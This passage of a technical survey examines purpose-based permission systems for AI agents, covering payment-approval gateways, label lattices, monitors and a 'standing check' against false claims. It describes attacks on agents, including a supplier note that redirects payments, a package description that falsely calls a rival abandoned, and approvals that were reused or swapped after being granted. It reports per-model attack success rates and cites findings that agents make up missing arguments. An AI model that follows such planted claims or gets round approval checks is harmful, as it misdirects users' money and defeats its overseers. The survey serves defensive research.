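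IntentCap would probably restrict the agent too much. The user has named an invoice but has not approved a payment or given an address for a complaint. The agent could read the invoice and compare it with the order, but the checker would find nothing in the message to support a payment. If the user did want to pay, the payment would be delayed.

With certificates, the result depends on the confidence score. If the score is low, the gateway asks the user what they meant. If the model interprets the request as a payment with high confidence, the gateway still treats the transfer as high-risk and sends it for review. A busy reviewer could then approve a tidy draft payment for a genuine invoice that the user wanted to dispute.

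AgentCap risks the most serious error because its monitor never compares the declared intent with the user's sentence. If the model wrongly decides that the user wants to pay, it declares `pay_bill` and asks for a token. The policy accepts this intent for `send_money`, and the account number comes from the company's own register. If the other conditions also hold, the money leaves the account before anybody has checked the invoice.

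An authored purpose would help in some of these cases. If the accounts department labels every unapproved invoice `finance/check`, and the transfer tool has the fixed purpose `finance/pay`, the monitor blocks the payment regardless of how the model interpreted the request. But if somebody approves the invoice and changes its label to `finance/pay`, and the user then decides to dispute the invoice, the monitor no longer blocks the payment.

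### The cost of asking

An agent can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, but people stop reading questions that they see too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its programming agent. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic was also arguing for a mode with fewer prompts. Still, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes this loss of attention and calls it approval fatigue.

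Models tend to ask for clarification too rarely when the decision is left to them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark in which ten models asked too rarely, especially late in a conversation, and another in which agents tended to make up missing arguments. This is a reason to let the monitor decide when to ask, as Zhu and Wang's gateway does.

A gateway that relies on confidence scores needs a threshold, and nobody can calibrate it properly. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) point out that a system can verify afterward whether a purchase was within budget, but never whether it matched what the user meant. Users' feedback mostly shows which results they will tolerate. Bhatia and Neuman recommend basing the threshold mainly on how easily someone could reverse the action. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026)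 adds another test, asking the user only if the answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about their goal.

Under these rules, the agent could read the invoice and compare it with the order without asking, because neither step changes anything. If the amounts differ, the user probably didn't mean for the agent to pay, so it could offer to draft a complaint. If they match, it could ask whether to pay 4,200 euros to Acme's account ending in 318. The user then has only one question to answer, and it is clearer than "What do you mean by 'sort out'?"

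As in TMA-NM, the approval then has to cover that exact payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a first implementation that verified only the text of the declared intent, so an attacker could get the text approved and then run a different action. A later version let an attacker reuse an approval and blocked only 77.8% of the attempts measured. The share blocked rose to 100% when each approval could be used only once.

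### When the task changes midway

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, notices an overcharge while the agent is working, and writes "dispute it instead". The agent may still have permission to pay.

Zhu and Wang's design can revoke the old certificate and issue a new one for the latest message. They also propose that certificates expire after a number of turns or a completed action, but their prototype uses only a time limit. The limit in their example certificate is five minutes, long enough for a payment to go out unless the gateway revokes the certificate first. IntentCap ties each lease to the current task and uses it up after one operation, though Zheng and colleagues do not test cases where the user changes their mind. An AgentCap payment token expires quickly, but the model can declare `pay_bill` again and get another one, because the policy does not take the new message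 into account.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what each permission depends on, so that when the user changes something, it cancels only the permissions affected. Cancelling all of them would be safe but tedious. In the paper's example, a user books flights for two passengers and then changes the second passenger's date. The system cancels the second passenger's choice of flight and keeps the first passenger's booking. If the new fare is $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the system asks only about the limit for the second passenger. For the invoice, it would cancel the permission to pay and keep the permission to read.

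The tests used cases in which permissions or facts changed and the system could get answers to at most four missing requirements. An agent that reused old approvals safely finished 25% of the cases, one that cancelled everything after a change safely finished 37.5%, and the selective method safely finished 91.7%. The cases were artificial, and the method needs a developer to specify correctly what depends on what.

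Stopping an agent halfway can also hurt the user. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and is then told to hand over the user's full bank history. The monitor rightly refuses and stops the task, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman propose that a permission include the action that would undo or limit the damage if the task fails.

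### Inference by a model or fixed declarations

The argument for letting a model infer the purpose is that nobody can list every request in advance. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to attach a file from a cloud drive to an email reply. The agent may have to search the drive and open several files first, and a fixed list might omit one of these steps. In ToolFence, a model turns the request into a set of capabilities without seeing any retrieved data. A deterministic monitor checks each call, and if a necessary capability is missing, a separate model decides whether to add it.

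On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Attacks spread over many steps were harder to stop. In another benchmark, 29.4% of them still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Keeping retrieved data away from the first model protects it from injected instructions, but the model can still misread a phrase such as "sort out" in the user's request.

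In *Permission isn't purpose*, published on the website of the software company Databricks, Sinha and Zaharia argue for fixed declarations of purpose. Their system, Omnigent, ties each session to a declared purpose. If an agent works without supervision, its owner sets the purpose when designing it. Otherwise, the agent may draft the purpose from the user's description, but a person must approve it and the agent cannot widen it afterwards. Sinha and Zaharia argue that an agent that set its own purpose while running could be persuaded to choose a broad one. Their evidence is a single demonstration, in which the policy stopped an agent from giving an outsider access to a customer table during a routine quality check.

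A comparison in the AgentCap tests also favours fixed rules. With GPT-4o, AgentCap's handwritten policies let the agent complete 78% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack. With Progent, a defence in which the model writes the policy for each task, the agent completed only 68%, because the policies often rejected legitimate arguments that the model had not anticipated. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote their policies, whereas a finance department does not know in advance what its staff will ask for.

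The two approaches can work together if inference only narrows a fixed limit, as it does in IntentCap and Zhu and Wang's gateway. The company could decide once that its assistant may check, dispute and pay invoices. For each request, a model that has seen only the user's words would choose among these purposes. Wrongly choosing `finance/check` would mean the user had to ask again, but wrongly choosing `finance/pay` might give the supplier money the company did not owe. The company therefore has good reason to require a clear instruction before any payment.

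## Ordering purposes and combining data authored for different ones

After identifying an action's purpose, the monitor has to compare it with the purposes of the data the action is based on. This is simple when the data is a single register entry. But a budget forecast that draws on several documents has no label from an author, so the system has to derive one from the documents' labels. The way it should combine them depends on what the order of purposes means.

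### Purposes as sets of operations

*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) defines such an order for cryptographic secrets, such as decryption keys and payment credentials. People share these secrets for narrow tasks, but they usually permit much more. For example, a hospital gives an analytics firm a key so that it can compute infection rates, but the key decrypts every patient record.

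In their notation, P′ ⊑ P means that P′ permits at most as much as P. This is the permissiveness order with another symbol. The purposes form a *bounded* lattice, which means that it also has a most permissive purpose, ⊤, and a least permissive one, ⊥. Each purpose P has two sets of operations:

- A(P), the admissible set, contains the operations that the mechanism permits.
- I(P), the intended use, contains the operations that the issuer meant to permit.

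A(⊤) contains every operation and A(⊥) contains none. In between, the mechanism has to satisfy *monotone attenuation*:

> If P′ ⊑ P, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A holder who passes on a narrower purpose therefore never passes on an operation that they lacked.

A(P) and I(P) can differ in two ways. A false permit is an operation that the mechanism permits but the issuer did not intend, and a false denial is an operation that the issuer intended but the mechanism refuses. Suppose a team issues a key for signing genuine builds of one product, but the mechanism checks only that the file's name starts with the product's name. Signing a malicious build with the right name is then a false permit. The signature scheme may still be unforgeable under the usual definition, which uses the rule in the code. Mittal and Thakkar define security relative to I(P), so signing the malicious build counts as a failure.

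In the finance example, suppose `finance/pay` allows a transfer to any account in the register. The payment to the test account is then a false permit. If the company instead allows only the accounts that somebody approved last year, a payment to a new supplier is a false denial. Nobody can identify either mistake until somebody writes down I(P), and even then I(P) covers only what a mechanism can observe. Mittal and Thakkar point out that the same $50 payment to the same merchant may settle an invoice or be a bribe.

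### A $50 token narrowed to $20

Their main example is a user who wants an assistant to pay one invoice of at most $50 to one merchant within the week. The purpose is a triple (M, C, T), made up of a merchant, a cap and a time window. A payment of amount a to merchant M′ at time t is admissible if:

> M′ is M or one of its outlets, a ≤ C, and t ∈ T

The token works as follows:

1. The user withdraws it from the bank for the purpose P₀ = (M, 50, T). The bank signs this purpose together with a public key, and the user holds the matching private key.
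2. The user gives the token and the private key to the assistant.
3. The assistant subcontracts part of the job. It generates a new pair of keys, writes P₁ = (M, 20, T) next to the new public key and signs both with the old private key. The subcontractor receives the token and the new private key, but not the old one.
4. The subcontractor offers the merchant $15 and signs the payment with the new key. The merchant checks the signatures, checks that P₁ ⊑ P₀, and accepts because 15 ≤ 20.
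5. If the subcontractor offers $40, the merchant refuses. The subcontractor could try to leave out P₁ and present only P₀, but it would then have to sign the payment with the old key.

Mittal and Thakkar distinguish three regimes of enforcement, and the token uses all of them. Under *confinement*, a violation is computationally infeasible, as when the subcontractor cannot widen $20 back to $50 without forging a signature. Under *mediation*, somebody blocks the violation, as the merchant does by refusing the $40. Under *accountability*, the violation is possible but can be traced to someone responsible. A merchant that keeps no records cannot tell whether the token has already been spent, so the design lets the bank trace a second payment. Each payment reveals r₁ = usd + a₁ and r₂ = sd + a₂, where u identifies the withdrawal, s, a₁ and a₂ are secret numbers fixed for the token, and d changes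 with each payment. Subtracting the second payment's values, r₁′ and r₂′, from the first's cancels a₁ and a₂, so (r₁ − r₁′) / (r₂ − r₂′) = u, modulo a large prime. The bank then looks up which account made the withdrawal, and that account is responsible even if a subcontractor spent the token twice. Mittal and Thakkar prove each guarantee separately and leave a joint proof open.

A token made out to Acme would also have prevented the payment to the test account, because the account's owner could not have redeemed it. But if the agent had taken the merchant's identifier from the wrong register entry, the token would have enforced that mistake. The token limits what its holder may do but does not record the purpose of the data the holder relied on.

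### Union or intersection

Someone who holds two keys can do whatever either key permits. Mittal and Thakkar require that a set of keys allow nothing beyond the union of the keys' intended uses. Holding two capabilities with purposes P and Q therefore permits the operations in A(P) ∪ A(Q).

Documents combine the other way. If a result depends on two documents, it should serve only the uses that both permit, so the operations are A(P) ∩ A(Q). Mittal and Thakkar do not consider documents, and this rule extends their definitions to the labels on retrieved data. Both cases "combine two purposes", and a developer who looks up how to combine labels will usually find an instruction to take the join. Whether that is right depends on the case and on the direction of the order:

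| What the system combines | Permitted operations | Permissiveness order | Denning's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two capabilities with one holder | Union | Join | Meet |
| Two documents in one result | Intersection | Meet | Join |

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues use Denning's direction throughout, so a join always moves toward restriction. The set operation depends on what the lists contain. For lists of permitted readers, the join is the intersection, because fewer readers means less freedom. If the lists instead name the people who may have written the documents, the join is the union, because more possible writers means less trust.

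Several policies may also apply to one piece of data, and either union or intersection can be the correct way to combine them. *The SPECIAL-K Personal Data Processing Transparency and Compliance Platform* (2020) describes a policy language that uses union, so an operation needs the support of only one of the basic policies. *Purpose-based access policy on provenance and data algebra* (2019) sorts purposes into a higher and a lower hierarchy and combines them differently in each. In its example, one policy grants `data analysis` and another grants `auditing`, both in the higher hierarchy, so the data may be used for both. In the lower hierarchy, the system intersects the two policies' purposes, and only `education` remains.

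Taking the union of two policies' purposes makes sense if each policy is a separate permission from somebody entitled to give it, such as a patient who first agrees to treatment and later to research. Taking the intersection makes sense if each policy is a limit, such as a hospital's own rule on top of a legal one. Software cannot tell from two lists of purposes whether they were meant as permissions or limits, so the format has to record this.

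The join can also permit more than the union of what the two purposes permit. Suppose one token permits a payment of up to $50 at a merchant's first outlet on Monday, and another permits up to $20 at its second outlet on Friday. In Mittal and Thakkar's lattice, the join takes the nearest common ancestor of the outlets, the higher cap and the shortest period that covers both days. It therefore permits $50 at a third outlet on Wednesday, which neither token does. A payment satisfies the meet exactly when it satisfies both purposes, and in this example no payment does. A monitor can therefore safely replace the labels of two documents with their meet, but shouldn't replace two capabilities with one capability for their join. Mittal and Thakkar's token avoids this problem because a holder presents one token per payment.

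### A forecast from two documents

The following three cases apply these definitions to made-up examples.

In the first case, a company has a payroll table for {payroll, budget} and a hiring plan for {budget, recruiting}. Each label is a set of uses, and one label is at or below another if it is a subset of it. A finance manager asks the agent for a forecast of next year's staff costs, which needs both documents. The forecast's purpose is:

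> {payroll, budget} ∩ {budget, recruiting} = {budget}

The agent may put the forecast in a budget report. If a recruiter asks for the forecast, the monitor blocks the request, although the recruiter may still read the hiring plan. This is sensible because if the forecast gives costs by team and one team has a single employee, the recruiter could read that person's salary from it. If the labels were combined by union, the forecast's label would be {payroll, budget, recruiting} and the recruiter would get the forecast.

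Few people who publish data have asked for the intersection rule. *Dr.Aid* (2021), which presents an automatic checker for data-governance rules, examines real data-use policies and finds that most do not specify how far they apply to derived data. Its own model permits merging by default. The exceptions include a CPRD policy for medical data, which sets stricter conditions for part of the data. A company that adopts the intersection rule is therefore more cautious than many publishers would require.

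The rule can also be too permissive. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) warns that merging two sets of data about a person can produce something more sensitive than either. A postcode and a date of birth may each be harmless, but together they can identify somebody. If both carry the purpose `research`, the intersection of their purposes also includes `research`, although neither author may have wanted researchers to identify anyone. The intersection is best treated as an upper limit, and a separate rule can restrict particular combinations further.

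### Purpose strings

The second case uses strings like DelegateGuard's, in which `finance/pay` is below `finance` because it begins with `finance` and a slash. The join of two strings is the prefix they share, so the join of `finance/test` and `finance/pay` is `finance`.

A grant for `finance` covers testing and paying, but also `finance/payroll` and anything later added under `finance`. An agent with one grant for testing and one for paying should keep them separate, because merging them into a grant for `finance` would add permissions that nobody gave.

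`finance/test` and `finance/pay` have no meet, because no string can begin with both. The same holds for any two strings where neither begins with the other. A company that wants a lattice must add an empty purpose, `none`, below every string, and a root above them so that `finance` and `marketing` have a join. Mittal and Thakkar complete their tree of merchants in the same way, with a wildcard at the top and an empty merchant at the bottom.

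Leaving out `none` is dangerous because the software still has to return a label when it combines two documents. If a programmer uses the shared prefix, a result from a test entry and a real entry gets the label `finance` instead of the correct label, `none`, which permits no use. The agent may then use the result for payments.

A more flexible solution is to make each label a set of strings, as Byun and Li do with their allowed purposes. Each string stands for itself and everything below it. For a union, the system merges the two sets. For an intersection, it compares every string in one set with every string in the other and, wherever one of the pair is below the other, keeps the lower one:

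> {finance, marketing/email} ∩ {finance/pay, marketing} = {finance/pay, marketing/email}

The empty set takes the place of `none`, and a holder of {finance/test, finance/pay} gains no access to `finance/payroll`.

### One unused document

In the third case, the agent's search for staff documents also returns a guide to interviewing candidates, whose label is {recruiting}. The guide contains nothing about costs, and the model makes no use of it. But it is in the context, and the planner cannot prove that it had no effect. A basic planner like the one in FIDES, which gives every output the label of the whole context, computes:

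> {payroll, budget} ∩ {budget, recruiting} ∩ {recruiting} = ∅

The agent may no longer use the forecast for anything, even the budget report that the manager asked for.

The problem grows with the number of documents. If each one independently had a 90% chance of permitting budget use, ten documents would all permit it about 35% of the time, and twenty about 12%. Real labels are not independent, since documents from one department tend to share purposes, but an agent that reads widely will eventually read an incompatible document. Reading another document can remove purposes from the intersection but never add any.

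### Labels on values and documents out of sight

One remedy is to label each value separately and combine only the labels of the values that a computation uses. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this with Haskell's type system. The agent acts by writing short programs, which a type checker examines before they run. In one example, every entry in a bibliography has to come from DBLP, a database of publications. Only the function that fetches an entry from DBLP can produce a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts no other type. The agent can sort and filter entries but cannot invent one. If it calls another agent for part of the work, that agent's program has to satisfy the same policy or a stricter one.

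A similar type for purposes would work for the forecast. The agent would write a program that takes the payroll table and the hiring plan as inputs, and the result would carry the label {budget}. The interview guide would not be an input, so its label wouldn't affect the result's label. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL, but they tested source and access policies, not purposes.

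The model still has to choose the inputs, and if it reads the documents to do so, they enter its context again. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids this with a planner that runs once per request, before any tool does, and writes a complete plan. The planner never receives a tool's output. Results from earlier requests remain in storage with their labels, and the planner receives only a description of each. For the forecast, it would receive "payroll table", "hiring plan" and "interview guide" and would probably leave out the third. Descriptions seem to be enough in most cases. When a later request depended on a stored result, the agent retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and in 89.9% with them.

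However, the agent completed far fewer tasks when the labels were enforced, even with nobody attacking it. On AgentDojo, it completed 53.0% of tasks without enforcement and 29.0% with it. On a version of the benchmark with several requests in a row, the two figures were 62.5% and 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to plans that pass untrusted tool results to actions requiring trusted ones. Stray documents in the planner's context can't have caused the drop, because the planner never saw any documents. Isolation therefore solves the problem of the interview guide, but a company would still have to deal with tasks that need data with incompatible labels. The experiments tested trust and confidentiality labels, so the drop for purpose labels is unknown. It would depend on how often people ask for work that crosses purposes.

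### Recovering from a label that permits too little

Sometimes nobody can tell from a description whether a document matters. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, let the agent read such a document without restricting everything it does afterward. Their labels consist of a set of permitted readers R and a level of trust t. They order labels by what they permit and combine them with a meet:

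> (R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

A set of purposes could be a third component. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label is too restrictive for an action, no amount of further reading can make the action permissible. They also list the steps that can. A missing prerequisite, such as a manager's review that has to come first, can be completed. If the label itself blocks the action, there are three other routes:

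- An authority, which may be a person or a program, approves the exact call once. The approval leaves the label unchanged and covers nothing else.
- A trusted program transforms the data, for instance by removing names, and the result gets a label that the company's policy specifies.
- If the label of some data is still unknown, a trusted program determines it, within a limit that the policy sets.

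The agent can also prevent the problem by reading the document in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of its context, which leaves the original context's label unchanged. For the interview guide, the branch starts with the two documents that the agent has already read and the label {budget}. When the agent opens the guide there, the branch's label falls to the empty set. The model finds nothing about costs in the guide, so the agent discards the branch and writes the forecast in the original context, which still permits budget use.

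If the guide had contained a relevant fact, the branch would have had to return it. Like FIDES, APPA can limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, but the answer may still be false and carries some information from the guide. The company's policy has to state whether such an answer may count as budget data. Otherwise, the answer keeps the branch's label, and the forecast has no permitted use.

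Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on 20 multi-step office tasks of their own design, with three models from 2026. The agents completed 88% to 90% of their runs, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the suggested remedies, while attacks still failed. This is good evidence that recovery, rather than a looser policy, makes the agent useful. The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence. Two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46% of the tasks, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both, and these policies lacked several of the rules that the tasks tested. On an outside benchmark with DeepSeek V4 Flash, both configurations completed more tasks than APPA, although some attacks on them succeeded. None of the tests involved purposes.

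APPA also checks the label that a call would produce before running it. In one of the office tasks, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to somebody outside the company. A monitor that checked only the label before the call would allow it, because the confidential data would not have been read yet. A tool that builds a forecast and sends it in one step would need the same check on its purpose label.

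### An authorized change of purpose

The remaining remedy is to ask somebody to permit the new use. Suppose the recruiter has a good reason to see the forecast. The hiring plan already permits recruiting but the payroll table does not, so only whoever controls the payroll table's purpose has to decide whether to allow it. Under the purpose-binding rule, an action with purpose a needs approval for every input i for which a ≤ pᵢ is false, so few approvals are needed when most inputs already permit the use.

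For personal data, purpose limitation restricts what that person can approve. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) notes that an incompatible purpose needs another legal basis, such as consent. Companies have sometimes changed purposes on their own. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) reports that in 2012 the navigation app Waze added device identifiers to the data that its privacy policy allowed it to share with advertising networks. Under US law, Waze might then assume that its users had consented. A purpose label can't protect users if the monitor lets whoever holds their data rewrite it in this way.

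The approval can change the label for later code, as a `grant` does in PurPL, or cover one exact call, as an approval does in APPA. For the recruiter's request, approving a single call is safer, because a label that permits recruiting in general would let the agent pass the forecast to any recruiter who asks.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) studies who may safely relax a label. Its labels cover secrecy and trust, and its order runs toward more restrictive labels. The paper imposes two conditions. *Robust declassification*, which comes from earlier work, requires that an attacker have no influence on what a system releases. *Transparent endorsement*, which the paper introduces, allows a system to raise its trust in a piece of data only if whoever supplied the data was able to read it.

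Without the second condition, people can exploit data they aren't allowed to read. In a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, the auctioneer accepts Alice's bid and sends it to both in sealed form. Bob can't read it, but the system lets him compute with it, so he submits "Alice's bid plus 1". The auctioneer endorses this as Bob's own bid and opens both, and Bob wins by 1. Similarly, a badly written password checker may accept the stored password itself as a user's guess, which lets in someone who never knew it. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that their type system rules out both kinds of flow. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) confirms that earlier definitions do not prevent them in general.

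Both conditions have plausible counterparts for purposes, though the proofs don't extend to them:

- Untrusted data must not influence the change of purpose. A sentence in the hiring plan claiming that finance has approved recruiting use should have no effect. The approval also has to name the exact forecast, or a compromised model could get the forecast approved and send the payroll table.
- Nobody should be able to have data approved as their own work if they could not read it. An agent that uses variables, like FIDES, makes this easy to get wrong. A recruiter asks for a memo, and the agent inserts salary figures through a variable without showing them to the recruiter or the model. If a finance manager approves "the recruiter's memo" for recruiting, the salaries go with it.

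In the second example, the monitor should compute the memo's label from everything the agent inserted and show the manager that the memo includes payroll data. The manager can then make the decision the label requires.

### Influence or supply

The purpose-binding rule requires every input to permit the action. "Input" can mean everything that may have affected the model's choice, which in practice is the whole context (the influence reading), or only the data that provided the action's arguments, such as the account number in a transfer (the supply reading).

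The argument for tracking influence is that an agent can misuse data without copying it. Suppose a manager asks the agent to invite five people to talks about voluntary redundancy. The agent reads the payroll table, picks the five highest earners and takes their addresses from the staff directory. The directory permits invitations, and no message mentions a salary. A monitor that checks only the tool-call arguments allows all five messages, although the agent used payroll data to choose whom to approach about redundancy. The assistant in Pandey and colleagues' example has the same problem, because its choice of a free day depends on a secret job interview. Girrens and Wang therefore track control dependencies as well. If a step in a plan runs only when some value meets a condition, the step takes on that value's label.

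The strongest practical argument for the supply reading is that nobody can measure influence inside a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the flows from different sources through a model as an open research challenge. A monitor that enforces the influence reading must therefore assume that everything in the context had an influence, so it blocks the budget report because of the interview guide. It also blocks correct payments once the test account is in the context, whereas the supply reading blocks only payments to that account. Costa and colleagues similarly let a message with untrusted text go to a recipient chosen in a trusted context. In the bibliography example of Zhou and colleagues, too, the entries must come from DBLP, but the agent may select them however it likes.

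In Mittal and Thakkar's terms, the influence reading produces false denials and the supply reading produces false permits. Which error is worse depends on the action. The harm a bank transfer can do depends mostly on the recipient and the amount, so checking the sources of those two arguments catches the mistakes that matter. When an agent selects people for redundancy, credit or a job, the harm lies in the selection itself, which a check on the arguments' sources misses.

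The supply reading also does little to loosen the restrictions when an argument is new prose. The model wrote the text of the forecast, and anything in its context may have supplied a phrase or a figure, so the two readings give the same result for such text.

Costa and colleagues describe an approach by Siddiqui and colleagues that narrows the gap. It identifies which messages influenced a response, then has the model generate the response again with only those messages in its context. The second version is about as useful as the first and can carry a less restrictive label. For the forecast, the system would drop the interview guide and generate the text again from the other two documents. The method requires extra model calls, and the choice of which messages to keep may depend on the dropped messages.

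A company can get the same result for sensitive decisions by starting with a clean context. Before the agent selects anyone, the system would fix the purpose of the decision and retrieve only documents that permit it. The payroll table would never reach the model that chooses the five people, and the monitor could enforce the influence reading without blocking anything because of a document that happened to be in the context. This works if the purpose is known before the agent starts retrieving documents. An agent that discovers halfway through a task that it has to make such a decision would need to restart that part in a new context.

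## Finding what a statement is about: the standing check

Suppose the company lets suppliers edit their own records in the finance register. Supplier A's record has the authored purpose `finance/pay`. It contains A's account number and a note from A that supplier B now takes payments at a different account. The note includes that account's number. A user asks the agent to pay B. The agent searches the register for B, finds A's note and proposes a transfer to the account in the note.

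The source check passes because the note comes from the company's own register and A wrote it while logged in as itself. The purpose check passes because both purposes are `finance/pay`. But A is not entitled to state B's bank details, even if the number is correct. As with the test account, marking the source as untrusted would also block payments to correct account numbers.

To stop this transfer, the monitor has to identify the note's subject, the person or thing it is about. It can then check A's standing, meaning whether A is entitled to make this kind of claim about B.

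### A false claim about a rival package

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, study the same problem in package registries, the catalogues from which programmers download ready-made code. In their main example, a user asks a coding agent to add one package for managing network connections. The agent finds two:

| | connreef | poolwarden |
|---|---|---|
| Last published | 27 August 2026 | 11 June 2025 |
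| Weekly downloads | 4,210,000 | 61,000 |
| Marked as deprecated | No | No |

Poolwarden's publisher says in its description that poolwarden is the "maintained successor to connreef" and that connreef is no longer developed. The claim about connreef is false, but the agent relies on it and installs poolwarden.

The publisher used its own account, edited only its own description and gave the agent no instructions. Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences in full and found that each of them checks one of three things, all of which are in order here:

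- Where the text came from. It comes from a legitimate publisher.
- How much the text influenced the decision. Descriptions are supposed to influence the choice of a package.
- Whether the action serves the user's goal. The user asked for a package, and the agent installs one.

A digital signature doesn't help much either. The attack succeeded in 69 of 72 cases when the package had a valid signature and in all 72 when it had none. In half the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature proves only who published the package.

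The attack's success depends on the model and on what the user tells it to look for. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package in 72 cases, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. Telling the agent to choose by publication date reduced the attack's success with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 72 cases to 45. In a shopping version, where the agent had to choose by a star rating it could read for itself, the most effective set of false claims changed only 4 of 59 choices.

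### The admissibility rule

Louck and colleagues represent a claim as a tuple with four parts:

| Part | Poolwarden's description | Supplier A's note |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The publisher of poolwarden | Supplier A |
| Subject | connreef | Supplier B |
| Predicate | Maintenance state | Account number |
| Value | Frozen | The number A gives |

The predicate is the kind of thing the claim states about its subject. For each predicate, the platform keeps a set, AUTHORITY(predicate), of those who may make such claims about anyone. In a package registry, for example, only the platform itself may mark packages as deprecated. In the finance register, the set for account numbers would probably contain the finance department. The rule is:

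> A claim is admissible if speaker = subject, or if speaker ∈ AUTHORITY(predicate). Otherwise, it is inadmissible.

The claim is inadmissible because Poolwarden and connreef have different publishers, and the registry has not authorised Poolwarden's publisher to state the maintenance status of other packages. A's note about B is inadmissible for the same reason.

The value is part of the tuple, but neither condition uses it, so the result would have been the same if the publisher had called connreef "actively maintained" instead of "frozen". The system can decide whether poolwarden's publisher owns connreef by looking up two fields, but deciding whether connreef is really frozen would require knowing its maintainers' plans and whatever work they are doing elsewhere, which no registry records. Of the 72 test claims, 48 mentioned nothing that the registry records in a field, so the system could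 not have checked them against one.

An inadmissible claim may still be true. If a maintainer warns that somebody else's package has a security flaw, the rule rejects the warning, even though it could be the most important sentence in the description. Louck and colleagues propose adding recognised security teams to the set allowed to issue security warnings, and they acknowledge that a platform that doesn't add them will suppress legitimate warnings.

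The sets are also rather coarse. Suppose B's parent company handles B's banking and writes to announce a new account. The finance department could add the parent to AUTHORITY(account number), but the parent could then state any supplier's account number. A separate set for each combination of predicate and subject would avoid this, though somebody would have to maintain many more sets.

### From a given tuple to a paragraph of prose

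Researchers have had rules of this kind since at least 1993, when Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin published a calculus that can express that a party "controls" a statement, meaning that the system accepts the statement if that party makes it. Louck and colleagues describe several later languages for deciding who may state what. DKAL distinguishes knowing a fact from knowing that somebody stated it. Binder attaches the signer's name to every imported statement, and SecPAL has rules that require the speaker and the subject to be the same.

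All of these assume that the tuple already exists. In Binder, a signed certificate might state that john_smith is an employee of bigco, with each part in its own place. A package description is a paragraph of marketing. The registry knows who published it, but the text usually reaches the model as a plain description of the package, without the speaker attached. (In SPKI, another of the older systems, "subject" means whoever receives a permission, so readers who consult that literature need to watch for the different usage.)

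The check therefore has two parts. The admissibility rule is deterministic and uses no model. Extracting the tuple from prose, including its subject, is less reliable because it requires a language model, which can make mistakes. In most of the tests, GLM-5.3, a model with published weights, read each description and reported any claim about another package on the agent's list. If the claim was inadmissible, the system removed the sentence containing it and let the agent choose again. An extraction error can make the system miss a claim or report one that isn't there, but it doesn't change which claims are admissible.

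### Tests on attacks and on honest descriptions

The main attack set has 72 cases, made from 24 pairs of packages across four package registries. Each pair appears in three versions that differ in how strongly the recorded facts favour the honest package. The check flagged all 72 cases, but Louck and colleagues regard this as their weakest evidence because they wrote every attack as a claim about a competitor, which is what the check looks for.

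Honest text is a better test of whether the check would be a nuisance. The check flagged 6 of 645 pairs (0.9%), 5 of 353 from the npm registry and 1 of 292 pairs of Amazon listings. Three of the npm flags were correct because the publisher did make a claim about another package. For example, the publisher of `neo-async` wrote in its description that it runs faster than `async`. None of the text flagged in the five npm pairs affected the agent's choice.

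The next experiment compared the check with other defences on 348 honest npm pairs and the 131 attacks (out of 144 attempts) that had succeeded against two undefended models. AttriGuard, one of the published defences, repeats a decision with outside text weakened to see whether that text caused the action.

| Defence | Successful attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
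| Standing check, removing one sentence | 130 | 0 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| Deleting every description | 131 | 40 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

CaMeL's strict policy stops every attack by refusing to choose any package from the catalogue. Louck and colleagues wrote the CaMeL policies themselves, since CaMeL has none for package registries, and they advise against reading the table as a ranking. Their own check scores zero mostly because it rarely acted, removing a sentence in only three of the 348 honest pairs.

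When the system skipped the check and removed every sentence it flagged as a claim about a competitor, it changed 3 of 353 honest choices with one model and 9 with the other. The affected publishers lost more than half of their descriptions. About half of the removed passages that the team inspected were publishers' descriptions of their own packages, which the system should have kept.

A further experiment covered thirteen other models from twelve vendors. The attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%), ranging from none of 24 with GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 with Mistral Nemo. When the team removed the offending sentence in those 426 cases, the models still chose the attacker's package in 44 (10.3%). They also did so in 28 when the team deleted the whole description, so some of the remaining choices must have had other causes, such as misreading the dates. Before the experiment, the team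 had predicted that the attack would survive on at most one model, but it survived on seven.

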